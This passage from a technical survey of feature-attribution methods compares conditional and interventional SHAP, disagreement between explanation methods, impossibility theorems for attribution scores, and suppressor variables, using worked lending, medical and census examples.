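They also compare the two methods on a function that returns the smaller of two features, again at (5, 1) with a baseline of zero. As in the earlier example with 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives the whole 1 to the smaller feature, and Baseline Shapley gives one half to each. For Baseline Shapley, the paper instead prints 2.5 and −1.5, which do not follow from its own definition. The printed numbers would be right under a different but also reasonable value function, in which an unknown feature drops out of the comparison, so that the first feature alone gives 5 and the second alone gives 1.

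### Duplicate columns and impossible applicants

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the conditional and interventional versions a "catch-22". Besides giving credit to unused features, the conditional version depends on which features are on the list. They imagine a model with features A and B, and then add a third feature, C, that always equals B. If $\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)$ is the change when A is revealed first, and $\Delta(A\mid B)$ is the change when B is already known, the score of A goes from

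$$\tfrac12\,\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac12\,\Delta(A\mid B)\quad\text{to}\quad \tfrac13\,\Delta(A\mid\varnothing)+\tfrac23\,\Delta(A\mid B).$$

With two features, A and B, A comes first in half of the orders. When a copy of B is added, A comes first in only a third of them. In the rest, B or its copy comes before A, so the information in B is already available when A is added.

Suppose the lender's table lists every debt twice, once in euros and once in cents. The conditional score for income changes from −4.25 to −3.33, and each debt column gets −1.83. The debt columns now total −3.67, larger in magnitude than income's score, although every applicant still gets the same prediction. If the duplicated feature were protected and its copy were an innocent-looking proxy, two audits of the same model could produce different scores just because they listed different features.

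The copy causes a different problem for the interventional version, whose scores depend on how the formula uses the two debt columns. If the formula uses only the first, the columns score −4 and 0. If it takes half of the debt from each, they score −2 and −2. Both formulas give the same result for every real applicant and differ only on inputs where the columns contradict each other, but the interventional version uses such inputs to calculate its scores.

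Kumar and colleagues give another example, in which a model's third feature is always the product of the first two. For a case with values 2, 3 and 6, filling in the third feature from another case might produce 2, 3 and −1. No real case has those values, so the model has learned little about such inputs. Its output for them may be close to arbitrary, but it still counts toward the scores, and a developer can even exploit such outputs to mislead an audit. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, found a similar problem in census data, where the interventional version can combine the marital status "never married" with the relationship "husband".

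### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a causal argument. They separate the features of a real person from the numbers that enter the algorithm. In the world, an applicant's income and debt may affect each other, or the loss of a job may have changed both. Inside the computer, only the entered numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them while leaving the other alone. To measure what the entered income does, one should therefore set it and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a value instead of observing it, this is

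$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the interventional value function. On this view, the SHAP software was right all along and the theory behind it was wrong. Researchers who tried to improve the software with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models on simulated data and smartphone measurements. They took a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct score, and the interventional scores came closer to it. This is weak evidence for their position, because for a linear model that "correct" score is the interventional score by definition. The causal argument supports their position better. It explains why testing a model on an impossible applicant is legitimate, since the computer accepts any numbers, but it doesn't show that we can learn anything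 useful about real applicants from the result.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is better in general. They recommend the interventional version, which is true to the model, for learning how a particular model works, and the conditional version, which is true to the data, for learning about the world through a model.

They tested the first half of this claim on Lending Club loans with a logistic regression. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their scores and set them to the average one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was expected because the interventional score in a logistic regression measures exactly how much that change would move the log-odds, the scale on which the model is linear. The conditional ranking did worse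 because it credited correlated features that had little or no effect on the output.

Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, so a gene that affects the response can be missing from the model. The conditional scores still give that gene some credit. This advantage depends partly on using Lasso. Elastic Net, a more popular method for this kind of data, spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, which leaves less for the conditional scores to correct.

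Credit for unused features can also be useful in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, while the conditional version gave it some importance because it is correlated with the features in the model. A conditional score for sex could similarly alert an auditor to a lender whose formula relies on stand-ins for sex. But the auditor could not tell from the score alone whether the formula uses sex or a stand-in, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis can also find stand-ins.

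### Putting causes first

Frye and colleagues take a different approach and give up the symmetry axiom. If one feature causes another and both carry the same information, symmetry forces them to share the credit equally, when a user might want to give it all to the cause. Asymmetric Shapley values keep the other three axioms and let the user weight the orders in which features become known:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{before } i \text{, and } i)-v(\text{before } i)\bigr].$$

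Here $\pi$ runs over the orders, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. Equal weights give the ordinary Shapley value. Putting all the weight on orders in which causes come before their effects favours root causes, while putting it all on orders in which effects come before their causes favours immediate causes.

If the lender believes that low incomes lead to large debts, income comes first. With the conditional outputs from the earlier table, income then gets the whole −7 and debt gets nothing. The lender's example now has at least five sets of scores.

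| Version | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −3 | −4 |
| Conditional | −4.25 | −2.75 |
| Conditional, with debt listed twice | −3.33 | −3.67 in total |
| Asymmetric, income first | −7 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, debt first | −1.5 | −5.5 |

All of them add up to −7, so completeness cannot help anyone choose between them.

The choice can matter a lot in real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before features such as education, occupation and marital status, which took only a rough idea of what causes what. Sex had a fairly small score under the ordinary conditional version and the largest score under the asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior beliefs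 a serious limitation, since two people with different beliefs would get different scores for the same model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses causal knowledge, but keeps the ordinary averaging over orders. It changes the value function to capture a feature's total effect, and splits that effect into direct and indirect parts.

Researchers still have not agreed on which version of Shapley values should be the default. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* described the marginal, or interventional, version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* stated that the conditional version "has become standard". *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice "not a settled matter" and adds that recent releases of TreeSHAP,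 the SHAP software for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version unless the user changes the setting. Many users will therefore have chosen that version without knowing it.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes two more options. One fills in unknown features with values drawn evenly from a fixed range, and the other takes those values from a similar case that has the outcome the user wants.

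### How often methods disagree in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares measure different things. They cared whether the methods listed the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

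The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement, for instance, is the share of top features that two methods have in common, and rank agreement also requires each feature to have the same rank in both. They then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input), and Gradient × Input (which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value).

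One test used a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, with only seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

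Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure rates of change, while the other two take account of the feature's value. For the lender's applicant, income had a rate of 3 and a share of −3, and both were correct. A user who knows this can ignore such a conflict, but the distinction between rates and shares does not explain why some methods disagree about shares.

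Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the defendant model. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and Gradient × Input 7.0%. Their reasons were often general. In a third of them, participants cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. In 32%, they said that one result matched their intuition better.

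Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was to the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or did not know what to do, comes from these 14 people, so it is a rough indication at best.

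### Choices within a single method

Even after choosing a method and a value function, a user has to decide which output to explain. The output of a logistic regression can be log-odds, a probability, or a decision to approve or refuse. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) derived approximate formulas for the scores under all three outputs, and did the same for the closely related probit model, using two independent features. They found that the sign of a score and the most important feature can both depend on which output is explained.

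Suppose a lender approves applicants when $x_1+x_2$ is at least 0. Both features have an average of 0, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and the lender approves half of the applicants. One applicant has $x_1=0.1$ and $x_2=-0.2$, so the lender refuses. The scores for the sum are 0.1 and −0.2. For the decision, Kumar and Chandran's formulas give −0.21 and −0.29.

The first feature is above average and raises the sum, but it now counts against the applicant. If only $x_2$ is known, the chance of approval is still 46%, because a large $x_1$ could make up for it. Learning that $x_1$ is only 0.1 removes that chance. A refused applicant who reads the second pair of scores might wrongly think that a lower $x_1$ would have been better.

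A global ranking also depends on how the local scores are combined. The SHAP software usually averages the size of each feature's scores, ignoring their signs. Suppose that, among 100 applicants, income always scores 1 or −1, while past bankruptcy scores −20 for the two people who have had one and about 0.4 for the other 98. The average size is 1 for income and about 0.8 for bankruptcy, so income ranks higher. If the lender instead ranks features by range, the difference between the highest and lowest score, bankruptcy ranks higher, with a range of about 20 compared with 2 for income.

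In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers. All of them used the standard global ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew that it hides rare but strong effects. The researchers then showed seven developers rankings based on four different summaries. The developers could use these rankings for tasks such as planning how to debug a model, and they became less certain that they understood the model. That was probably an improvement, because a single average leaves out so much. But they worried about the time needed to compare several rankings, and quick answers were one reason they used SHAP.

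### Attempts to make the scores agree

Later research has found more sources of disagreement and tried to reduce it. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies models that detect floods in radar images, describes how a single method's result can change with the baseline and with how it covers parts of an image. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where different explanations agree, and traces disagreement to how a method fills in unknown features and how it divides the effect of features that act together.

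*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more. A developer can then decide how much disagreement to accept. This could make a model easier to explain, but methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

A theorem in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) helps to explain when methods are likely to agree. It covers methods that satisfy dummy, linearity, and completeness for a fixed baseline. For a smooth model, the scores from any such method equal the slopes multiplied by the distances from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only small changes in the scores, the remainder's size has an upper limit that shrinks as the model gets closer to linear. These methods must therefore nearly agree on nearly linear models, which least need explaining,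 and can differ more on strongly curved ones. This fits Krishna and colleagues' finding that methods disagreed at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regressions.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider the usual axioms too restrictive and keep only linearity. They first choose scores for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and then combine these scores to get the scores for any continuous model. Different choices for the simple models lead to several existing methods. The user still has to choose, but only for models simple enough to judge by eye.

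Attribution scores depend on the model as well as the prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of the comparisons, the models differed on at least one of the three most important features, and in 8.0% they had none of the three in common. Both sets of scores may be correct, because the models work differently. If sex is among the top three features for a logistic regression but not for a forest of decision trees, an audit based on the top three will flag only the logistic regression, even when both models make the same prediction about the same person.

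## Does a score say what would happen if the feature changed?

A refused applicant who learns that income scored −3 may wonder what a higher income would have done. For the lender's formula, anyone can work this out by dividing each score by the applicant's distance from the average, which gives −3 ÷ (4 − 5) = 3 for income and −4 ÷ (6 − 4) = −2 for debt. These are the formula's coefficients, so each extra unit of income adds 3 points and each extra unit of debt subtracts 2.

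This works because the formula is linear. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the trend between the average applicant and this one continues if the feature changes further. Most models that people need explained are nonlinear, and in those models a feature can have the same score whether increasing it would raise or lower the prediction.

### Same score, opposite effects

Take two models with one feature, $x$, whose values spread evenly from −1 to 1:

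$$f(x)=x,\qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x<0\\ -x & \text{if } x\ge 0\end{cases}$$

With a single feature, the SHAP score is the output minus the average output. The case to explain is $x=0.5$.

| Model | Output at 0.5 | Average output | Score | Output at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| $g$ | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.6 |

Raising $x$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$, yet both scores are +0.5. The score for $g$ is positive because $g$ is very low when $x$ is negative, which pulls its average down to −1. Every method that satisfies completeness gives +0.5 for the same baseline, because there is only one feature to receive the gap between the output and the baseline. Showing the prediction next to the score doesn't reliably distinguish the two cases either. Adding 1 to every output of $g$ gives a model with an output of 0.5 and an average of 0, like $f$, but its output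 still falls as $x$ rises.

Even within a single model, the same change to a feature can have opposite effects on two people with the same score. In the quadratic from Kumar and colleagues, $2-(x-1)^2$, which peaks at $x=1$, people at $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$ both have a score of 1.75. Increasing $x$ slightly would help the first person and harm the second.

With several features, the scores can also hide which feature has the larger effect. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that multiplies its features together:

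$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

The model multiplies its $d$ features, which are independent and each have an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero, so the last feature to become known gets credit for the whole output. Each feature comes last in an equal share of the orders, so each scores $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value. With two features at 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and both score one half. But adding 1 to the first feature raises the output by 0.1, while adding 1 to the second raises it by 10.

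A feature can score zero even when a small change to it would change the output sharply, so a zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs $\cos(2\pi x_1)+\sin(2\pi x_2)$, with both features spread evenly from −1 to 1. At $x_1=\tfrac14$ the cosine is zero, which is also its average, so the first feature scores zero. But as $x_1$ rises, the output falls as steeply there as it does anywhere.

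### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem affects every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

In their setting, a user has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near one case. The question might be whether a slightly higher value of a feature would raise the output. The user sees the feature's score and follows some rule for answering, such as "yes if the score is positive". The rule may involve chance, so let $r(s)$ be the probability that the user answers yes to a score of $s$. Let $M_1$ be the models for which the true answer is yes, let $M_0$ be the models for which it is no, and let $s(m)$ be the score under model $m$. Two numbers then describe how good the rule is:

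$$\text{sensitivity}=\inf_{m\in M_1} r\bigl(s(m)\bigr),\qquad \text{specificity}=\inf_{m\in M_0}\bigl[1-r\bigl(s(m)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Sensitivity is the user's chance of being right when the answer is yes, for the least favourable model. Specificity is the same thing when the answer is no. (The symbol inf stands for the lowest value over the set.) A perfect rule would have a value of 1 for both. The theorem states that, for any rule at all,

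$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A user can reach that limit by guessing at random without looking at the score, so by this standard no way of reading the score is better than guessing. For example, someone who randomly answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The theorem needs two assumptions besides completeness and linearity. First, the baseline must include inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. A lender's baseline of all applicants easily meets this condition if the question is about a small raise in income. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that someone can change a model outside the neighbourhood without changing it inside. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not, because changing a linear model's slope in one place changes it everywhere.

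The idea of the proof is to use that freedom to produce any score one likes. The models $f$ and $g$ belong to a family that shows how. Let the slope be $a$ below zero and $b$ above zero, so that $f$ has slopes of 1 and 1, and $g$ has slopes of 3 and −1. A short calculation gives the score at $x=0.5$:

$$s=\frac{a+b}{4}$$

Only $b$ affects what happens near the case, but $a$ counts just as much towards the score. For example, a model with $b=1$ and $a=-9$ rises at 0.5 and has a score of −2, while a model with $b=-1$ and $a=-7$ has the same score but falls at 0.5. Any score $s$ can come from a rising model with $b=1$ and $a=4s-1$ or from a falling model with $b=-1$ and $a=4s+1$.

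A user who sees $s$ has to treat both models alike. If the user answers yes with probability $r(s)$, they are right with probability $r(s)$ for the rising model and $1-r(s)$ for the falling one. Sensitivity can't exceed the first number and specificity can't exceed the second, so their sum is at most 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one can add a bent piece for a single feature to the rest of the model and track its effect on that feature's score.

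The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness and depends only on the model's behaviour at the case itself. At $x=0.5$ it is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, which is correct for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for smooth models and small enough changes, the gradient can be used to distinguish a feature that affects the output from one that barely does. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing, however small the change. The gradient loses this advantage for larger changes. In the quadratic model, the gradient at $x=0.5$ is +1, but raising $x$ from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the output from 1.75 to −0.25.

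### Typical models and trained networks

The theorem is about the worst-case model in a class, which users rarely encounter. A rule could fail for a few contrived models and still be right almost all the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection. They proved that, in a simple family of randomly drawn models, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. The two-slope family shows how probabilities of this size can arise. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. The score has the wrong sign when $a$ is larger in size than $b$ and has the opposite sign. Each of these conditions holds half of the time, so the sign is wrong in a quarter of the models. If $a$ can range from −3 to 3 instead, the share rises to 5 in 12, or about 42%. The more the model varies far from the case, the closer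 this share gets to one half.

The slopes of a trained model aren't random, so calculations like this can't show how often the sign misleads in practice. To investigate that, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 examples. They then tested whether the scores could be used to answer two kinds of question.

- Recourse: is the output higher, on average, when the feature is somewhat above its present value than when it is somewhat below?
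- Spurious features: does the output stay the same when the feature changes a little?

Here, "spurious" means only that a feature makes no difference to the model's output for inputs close to the one being explained, whether or not it should.

The researchers found the true answers by running the networks on changed inputs. For each method, they then measured how sensitivity and specificity trade off as the user's cutoff for the score changes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better. On images, every method was close to random guessing, including those the theorem doesn't cover.

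To test LIME, Bilodeau and colleagues drew inputs from a bell curve around the case and fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. That is close to measuring an average slope nearby, which is what is needed to answer the two questions. The usual LIME software samples from the whole range of the training data, so its coefficients can reflect a much wider region. With the standard settings, it may not have the same advantage.

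These experiments were small by machine learning standards, with only 20 examples, and they relied on one research group's choice of how far "nearby" extends. But they show that the failure also occurs in ordinary networks trained on ordinary data, not just in functions built for a proof.

Bilodeau and colleagues leave the conditional version of SHAP open for later work, but the example of $f$ and $g$ still applies to it. With only one feature, there are no other features to predict from it, so the conditional and interventional versions are the same.

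### Seeing more than one score

The theorem also assumes that the user has only one score to go on, and Enouen and Liu base their reply on this assumption. They argue that a SHAP score measures how far a feature's present value raises the output above the average, and was never meant to measure how the output would change if that value changed. They call it "ill-posed" to test SHAP as if it were a gradient.

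Enouen and Liu propose using a whole curve of scores instead, recomputing a feature's score for each value it could take while the other features stay fixed. For $f$, the curve is a straight line that rises from −1 to 1. For $g$, it rises from −2 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$, then falls to 0 at $x=1$. Both curves equal 0.5 at the case being explained, but the curve for $f$ is rising there and the curve for $g$ is falling. Enouen and Liu show that people can use such curves to answer the recourse and spurious-feature questions. They add that this does not contradict the impossibility results, which concern the score at a single point.

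The curves become unreliable when features interact. Enouen and Liu prove, for the conditional version, that the curves can answer every question about a class of models only if the class has no interactions. They count features as interacting if their effects depend on each other, as in a product, or if they carry overlapping information because they are correlated. In both cases, the Shapley value splits the shared part equally among the features involved, and a reader can't undo the split. Suppose a model multiplies two features, whose values are 10 and 0.1. When the first feature goes from 10 to 11, the output rises by 0.1, but the first feature's score rises by only 0.05. The other 0.05 goes to the second feature, even though its value hasn't changed. For a product of $d$ features, the curve's slope is only $1/d$ of the true slope.

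Enouen and Liu suggest that practitioners check SHAP by training an additive model on the same data. An additive model adds up a separate function of each feature, and people can plot and read these functions. If the additive model is as accurate as the complicated one, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that data. If it is much less accurate, interactions between features probably matter and there is reason to doubt the scores. In their experiments on photographs of birds, they found a large gap in accuracy between the two kinds of model. This fits the near-guessing results on images, although the two studies measured different things.

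This defence is awkward because drawing the curve requires running the model at many values of the feature. A user who can do that can see directly from the outputs whether the prediction goes up or down.

The theorem does not apply to linear models, for which a single score is enough. This is nearly true of models that are close to linear, because the result of Taimeskhanov and Garreau shows that these models' scores stay near the slope times the distance from the baseline. Dividing by that distance, as in the lender's formula, then gives approximately the slope. But when the distance is small, the division magnifies any error. If an applicant's income is almost average, a tiny error in the score can make the estimated slope badly wrong, and if the income is exactly average, the score is zero whatever the slope.

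### What the reader has to know about the model

So a score's usefulness can depend on whether the reader knows that the model is linear. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general theory.

The analysis starts with what the user already knows, expressed as a class of possible models. Suppose an applicant knows that a lender uses a decision tree, which splits applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives everyone in the same group, or leaf, the same output. Learning the prediction leaves only the trees that give this prediction for this case, a set called $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. Receiving an explanation narrows these further to the trees that would also produce this explanation, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$.

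Ruling out a few trees isn't enough to make an explanation useful, because the remaining ones may still allow any predictions for everybody else. Günther and colleagues therefore draw a random sample $S$ of other cases and list every combination of predictions that the trees in each set can give for it. They call the explanation informative if, for a large enough sample,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq \mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0.$$

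The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a combination of predictions that was possible before. Otherwise, the applicant learns nothing about how the model treats other cases, including the same applicant with a higher income.

| Explanation | Informative if the user knows the model is | Uninformative if the model may be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | linear, or smooth with a limit on how fast its slope changes | any smooth function, or a linear function with tiny wiggles |
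| SHAP, interventional version | a decision tree with a known maximum depth | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each |

The wiggles in the first row can be too small to noticeably affect any prediction. They still make the gradient unreliable, because even a tiny wiggle can be arbitrarily steep.

The result for trees follows from how SHAP uses the model. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 6, the interventional scores depend on the outputs for people with an income of exactly 4, the outputs for people with a debt of exactly 6, and the overall average. If both features vary continuously, a random sample of other applicants contains nobody who matches either number exactly. A tree with enough splits can therefore give everyone in the sample any prediction and still produce the same scores for this applicant. Limiting the tree's depth removes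 that freedom, because a tree of depth $K$ applies at most $K$ splits to each case, so it has at most $2^K$ leaves and can't fit more than that many predictions independently.

Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explained cases, so collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. This matters because people often average SHAP scores over a dataset to learn about the model as a whole. The theorem also explains an apparent conflict with Enouen and Liu, who regard additive models as the case where SHAP succeeds. The sum of one-feature trees in the table is an additive model, yet SHAP is uninformative for it. Enouen and Liu assume that the reader has the complete curve for each feature, while Günther and colleagues assume that the reader has only scattered points from it, and a deep tree's output can vary arbitrarily between those points.

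Impossible applicants are a problem here too, as they are for the interventional version. If two features always have equal values in the data, the scores can be uninformative even for very coarse models whose outputs are constant on the squares of a grid. Someone could obtain any scores they wanted by changing the outputs for inputs that never occur, without changing any real person's prediction.

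This theory requires certainty, which makes its negative results easier to reach. The class of all decision trees includes bizarre trees that no training algorithm would produce. A user who considers them unlikely might reasonably learn something from a score, even if the score doesn't strictly rule them out. Günther and colleagues leave probabilistic arguments to future research, and they accept that explanations can be useful hints when people explore data or debug code. Their framework covers only tabular data so far.

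The positive results are weak, however, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes anything, even if it doesn't answer the user's question. Suppose a tree with two splits outputs −2 when $x$ is below 0, 0 when $x$ is between 0 and 0.6, and −1 above that. If $x$ is again spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average output is −1.2 and the SHAP score at $x=0.5$ is +1.2. Raising $x$ to 0.7 lowers the output from 0 to −1, so the positive score is misleading about the effect of this increase, even though SHAP is informative for this class of shallow trees. Günther and colleagues themselves call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

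They advise giving people some facts about the model along with the scores, such as the maximum depth of its trees or a limit on how quickly its output can change.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on inputs that answer it. For $f$ and $g$, entering 0.6 in place of 0.5 shows which way each output moves. To answer the recourse question, a user can draw many values of the feature slightly above and slightly below the present one, run the model on all of them, and compare the average outputs for the two groups. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many runs are enough for a chosen accuracy, which is about 20,000 in one of their examples. By comparison, Kernel SHAP with 1,000 sampled coalitions and 100 reference cases runs the model 100,000 times for a single explanation.

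Querying the model directly becomes difficult when several features can change together, because in the worst case the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Trying ten values for each feature takes ten runs for one feature, a thousand for three, and ten billion for ten. Direct queries therefore work best for narrow questions, and someone has to choose those questions.

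In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) used such queries to test a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. They trained the model (XGBoost, which combines many decision trees) on 50 different splits of data from 435 patients in a British trial. For each patient, they changed one feature to the next-worse value that occurs in the data, kept everything else fixed, and checked whether the predicted risk fell, which doctors expect never to happen.

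| Feature made worse | Queries in which predicted risk fell | Correlation between the feature's value and its SHAP score |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | −0.66 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | −0.85 |
| Age | 40.0% | +0.34 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | +0.87 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | +0.84 |

Adding carcinoma in situ, a sign of more advanced disease, lowered the predicted risk in nine queries out of ten, in one case by 20 percentage points. The model's accuracy did not reveal this problem.

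The figures from Abbas and colleagues support a narrower claim than their conclusion that SHAP missed the reversal. They show that the usual importance plot missed it, since the plot ranks features by the size of their scores and neither tumour stage nor carcinoma in situ was in its top ten. The reversal was visible in the signs, because the negative correlations in the first two rows mean that worse disease tended to go with lower scores.

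The last two rows are less favourable to SHAP. The correlations for tumour diameter and number of tumours are strongly positive, as a doctor would hope. Yet making the tumour larger lowered the predicted risk in more than a quarter of the queries, and adding tumours lowered it in almost a fifth, by as much as 12 points. The signed scores reflected the general trend across patients but did not show the exceptions, so a doctor who relied on them could be wrong about an individual patient.

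Abbas and colleagues then retrained the model under a rule that worsening any of seven chosen features could never lower the predicted risk. The reversals disappeared, as the rule guarantees, and accuracy did not fall. These results come from a single trial, and nobody has yet tested the model on patients from outside it. Both the test and the retraining depend on knowing in advance whether a change in a feature should raise or lower the risk. Published guidelines gave this direction for seven of the model's 18 features, so the other eleven could not be tested this way.

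## Does a high score mean the feature is linked to the outcome in the world?

The bladder cancer model predicted a lower risk for patients with carcinoma in situ, and its SHAP scores reflected this. Doctors knew not to conclude that more advanced disease protects people. On a less familiar subject, where nobody may know the right answer in advance, a reader could mistake such scores for a discovery.

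Someone who sees a large score for debt in a model that predicts loan defaults might make any of three claims:

- The model uses debt to compute its output.
- Debt is statistically associated with default, so knowing a person's debt helps to predict whether they will default.
- Debt causes default, so paying some of it off would make default less likely.

A model that predicts loan default can use shoe size because of a coincidence in a small training set. It can also ignore a feature that is strongly associated with default if another feature carries the same information. And debt could be associated with default without causing it, for instance if losing a job leads to both.

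SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients use the model's outputs, not the recorded outcomes. Their scores therefore support at most the first claim, and conditional SHAP does not always support even that, because it can credit features the model ignores. Other importance measures do use the outcomes, for example by checking how much a model's errors grow without a feature. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for such measures, warns that they show how much predictions rely on a feature and do not imply that it has a causal effect.

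### A feature that only cancels noise

It is tempting to think that an accurate model must have learned real associations, so that any feature it uses heavily is associated with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a simple counterexample. The outcome is a signal $z$, which is 1 or −1. The first feature is the signal plus some noise $\eta$, and the second is the same noise alone:

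$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad f(x)=x_1-x_2=z.$$

The second feature is unrelated to the outcome, so a model using only it would do no better than chance. But subtracting it from the first feature removes the noise and makes every prediction correct. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

Suppose the noise is also 1 or −1, independently of the signal, which gives four equally likely cases. The SHAP scores below are for the first and second features, in that order.

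| Signal | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Interventional scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, −1 | −½, −½ |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2, 1 | −1, 0 |

In the two middle rows, the interventional version gives all the credit to the suppressor, the feature that is unrelated to the outcome. The mean absolute score over the four cases is 1 for both features, so the usual global ranking would place them equally. The conditional version gives the suppressor less credit, but still half in two of the cases.

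Real suppressors are rarely this simple. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model uses age to work out whether a patient's reading is high for their age. For the same reading, the model therefore predicts a lower risk for an older patient, and the scores for age reflect this. A doctor who sees these scores might wrongly conclude that the disease is less common in older people, or might know that it isn't and reject a good model.

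### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues turn this problem into a test for explanation methods. A method has the statistical association property if a nonzero score always indicates that the feature is associated with the outcome:

$$e_j \text{ indicates importance}\;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y.$$

Here $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$, $Y$ is the outcome, and the crossed-out symbol means "not independent of". The implication holds in only one direction, so a method may give a score of zero to a feature that is associated with the outcome.

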